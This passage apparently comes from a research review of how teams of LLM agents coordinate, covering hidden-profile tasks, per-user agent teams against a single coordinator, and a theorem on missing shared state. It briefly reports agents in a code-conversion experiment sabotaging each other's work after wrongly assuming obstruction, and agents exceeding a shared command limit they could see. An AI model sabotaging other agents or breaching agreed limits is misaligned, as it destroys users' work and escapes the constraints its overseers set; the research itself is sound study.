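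Shared training had a visible effect here too. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This kind of similarity was also a handicap in the guessing game with ten agents.

Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a hidden-profile task with two options, such as two job candidates. Across 400 episodes per model, the majority of the group chose correctly about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5 and between 17% and 36% of the time with the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%.

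With two options, groups that voted at random would be right about half the time. The weaker models did worse than that because the shared facts misled them and discussion didn't correct the mistake. Mythos 5's result is the clearest sign that a stronger model can pool scattered facts much better under the same conditions, but it still scored about 15 points below a single agent. The experiment doesn't show whether Mythos 5's agents volunteered their private facts more often or were more willing to change their minds when they heard one.

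In a third experiment, three copies of a model each had instructions to convert the same program into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, often after working out that their instructions conflicted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents had misjudged each other's intentions, a kind of misunderstanding that tests about objects and facts don't cover.

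### One agent each, or one for everyone

People who delegate to their own agents may also want different things, as roommates do when they share a food order. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, against a single coordinator that served every user. Its 77 scenarios covered four environments in which users compete for something limited: a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a full clinic calendar, and a group order or booking. The models were Qwen3.8-max and the Claude and GPT-5.6 models that Shekkizhar and colleagues used, though not every model ran in every environment.

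The coordinator did better on average in all four environments. These are the results for the two Claude models in three of them, with team members able to message each other:

| Environment | What the score counts | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
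| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

This gap has causes other than misunderstanding. The coordinator sees every request at once and has no user to favour. A team agent that uses up the shared budget on its own user's jobs may still understand the others well. Many agents in larger teams also did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted on the computing budget at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did so in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 82% and 25%.

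The group orders give the clearest case of a failure in communication. In 94% to 99% of the completed orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But the program delivered messages between turns, so the agent could place the order before the request reached its input. The request arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of orders. When it did, the order met the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't. A sender who assumed that a sent message had been understood would often have been wrong, because the message hadn't yet reached the other agent.

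Paliskara and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning the failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. These are the shares of failed orders that honoured the request the next time:

| Condition | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun without changes | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Checkout blocked until messages are read | 73.1% | 62.3% |

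The top row shows that nearly half of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed, so testing a remedy on failed runs without this comparison would greatly overstate the remedy's effect. Beyond that baseline, the rule rescued an extra 28% of orders for Opus 5 and 32% for Sonnet 5. Appointing a lead did almost nothing here, although it helped in the environment with the computing budget.

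In the clinic, Opus 5 teams booked fewer patients successfully than the coordinator when a patient's details were scattered across several calls. But for 57% of the patients they failed to book in time, the agent responsible had every relevant fact by its last action. Most of these agents had offered a later date to avoid displacing a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0% against 69.5%), perhaps because the shared patient notes already gave them the information they needed.

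Three extra instructions raised the teams' success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than either coordinator's, though the coordinators hadn't received the instructions. One instruction told agents to book a same-day visit and not offer alternatives. Another told them to act on information even if it came through a relative. For Opus 5, sets of instructions that left out the advice about relatives worked about equally well, so its teams seem to have failed mainly because they misunderstood the clinic's priorities.

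### Missing state or missing skill

The rule about reading messages worked by getting a fact to the agent that needed it, without making agents any better at reasoning about each other. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) generalizes this, arguing that teams fail because the agent that acts can't see something it needs to know about the state of the world, or because no agent is responsible for a constraint on the whole team, and that better reasoning can't make up for either problem.

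The central theorem concerns situations that look identical to an agent. Let C(x) be the set of valid actions when the world is in state x. An agent can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every observation y it might make:

the sets C(x), taken over all states x that would produce y, have at least one action in common

If k states look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them, the best guessing strategy succeeds with probability 1/k. Adding agents that only talk among themselves doesn't help, because their messages can't contain information that none of them has observed.

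Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which teams commit, undo and reapply changes to a shared setting. A model had to say which version was current. It solved all 40 when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, three histories looked the same, so guessing would get about 13 right. The model scored between 12 and 17, whether it reasoned for longer, took on several roles or voted. When one sentence stating the missing fact was added, it solved all 40 again.

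This result is sound but almost guaranteed, because no agent had the missing fact and no amount of social skill could have supplied it. But in most of the failures in this section, an agent on the team did have the fact. Heng accepts that these are failures of protocol and that success was possible. In the test accounts example, the database agent couldn't tell whether "drop" meant exclude or delete, but the reporting agent knew. Asking would have been a valid action under either reading.

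Another of Heng's studies suggests that showing agents the missing state isn't always enough. A team of three agents had a joint limit of 20 commands and exceeded it in all five runs. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded it in four of five. They stayed within the limit in every run only when the program refused the 21st command, which makes success automatic. Heng concludes that a shared limit needs something to enforce it, which is reasonable advice for a designer. But the agents in those four runs had the information and didn't act on it, much like the agents in the clinic.

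Other evidence supports giving agents more information. In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, letting agents look up documents reduced failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that received the release manager's order of priorities did about as well as a team with a lead. Groups that had nearly always failed a hidden-profile task solved it almost every time when Li and colleagues had a program post every agent's private facts.

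But a remedy's success doesn't show what was missing, because posting every fact makes up both for agents that have no way of sharing and for agents that don't think to share. Missing state alone can't easily explain the improvement with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's hidden-profile task, since every group had the same facts between its members and the weaker models mostly failed to pool them. Anthropic concludes that models know in the abstract how to treat other sources but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting".

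Telling an agent who has the missing fact, without revealing the fact, can separate the two diagnoses. If the agent then asks and succeeds, it had the skill to ask but didn't know whom to ask, or didn't think to. In their legal cases, Shekkizhar and colleagues varied whether the task named the person holding the missing documents. Lead agents usually contacted a colleague when it did and often contacted nobody when it didn't, although they had a directory of colleagues either way. They could have found out who had the documents by looking in the directory and asking, so they mostly lacked the habit of looking for missing information.
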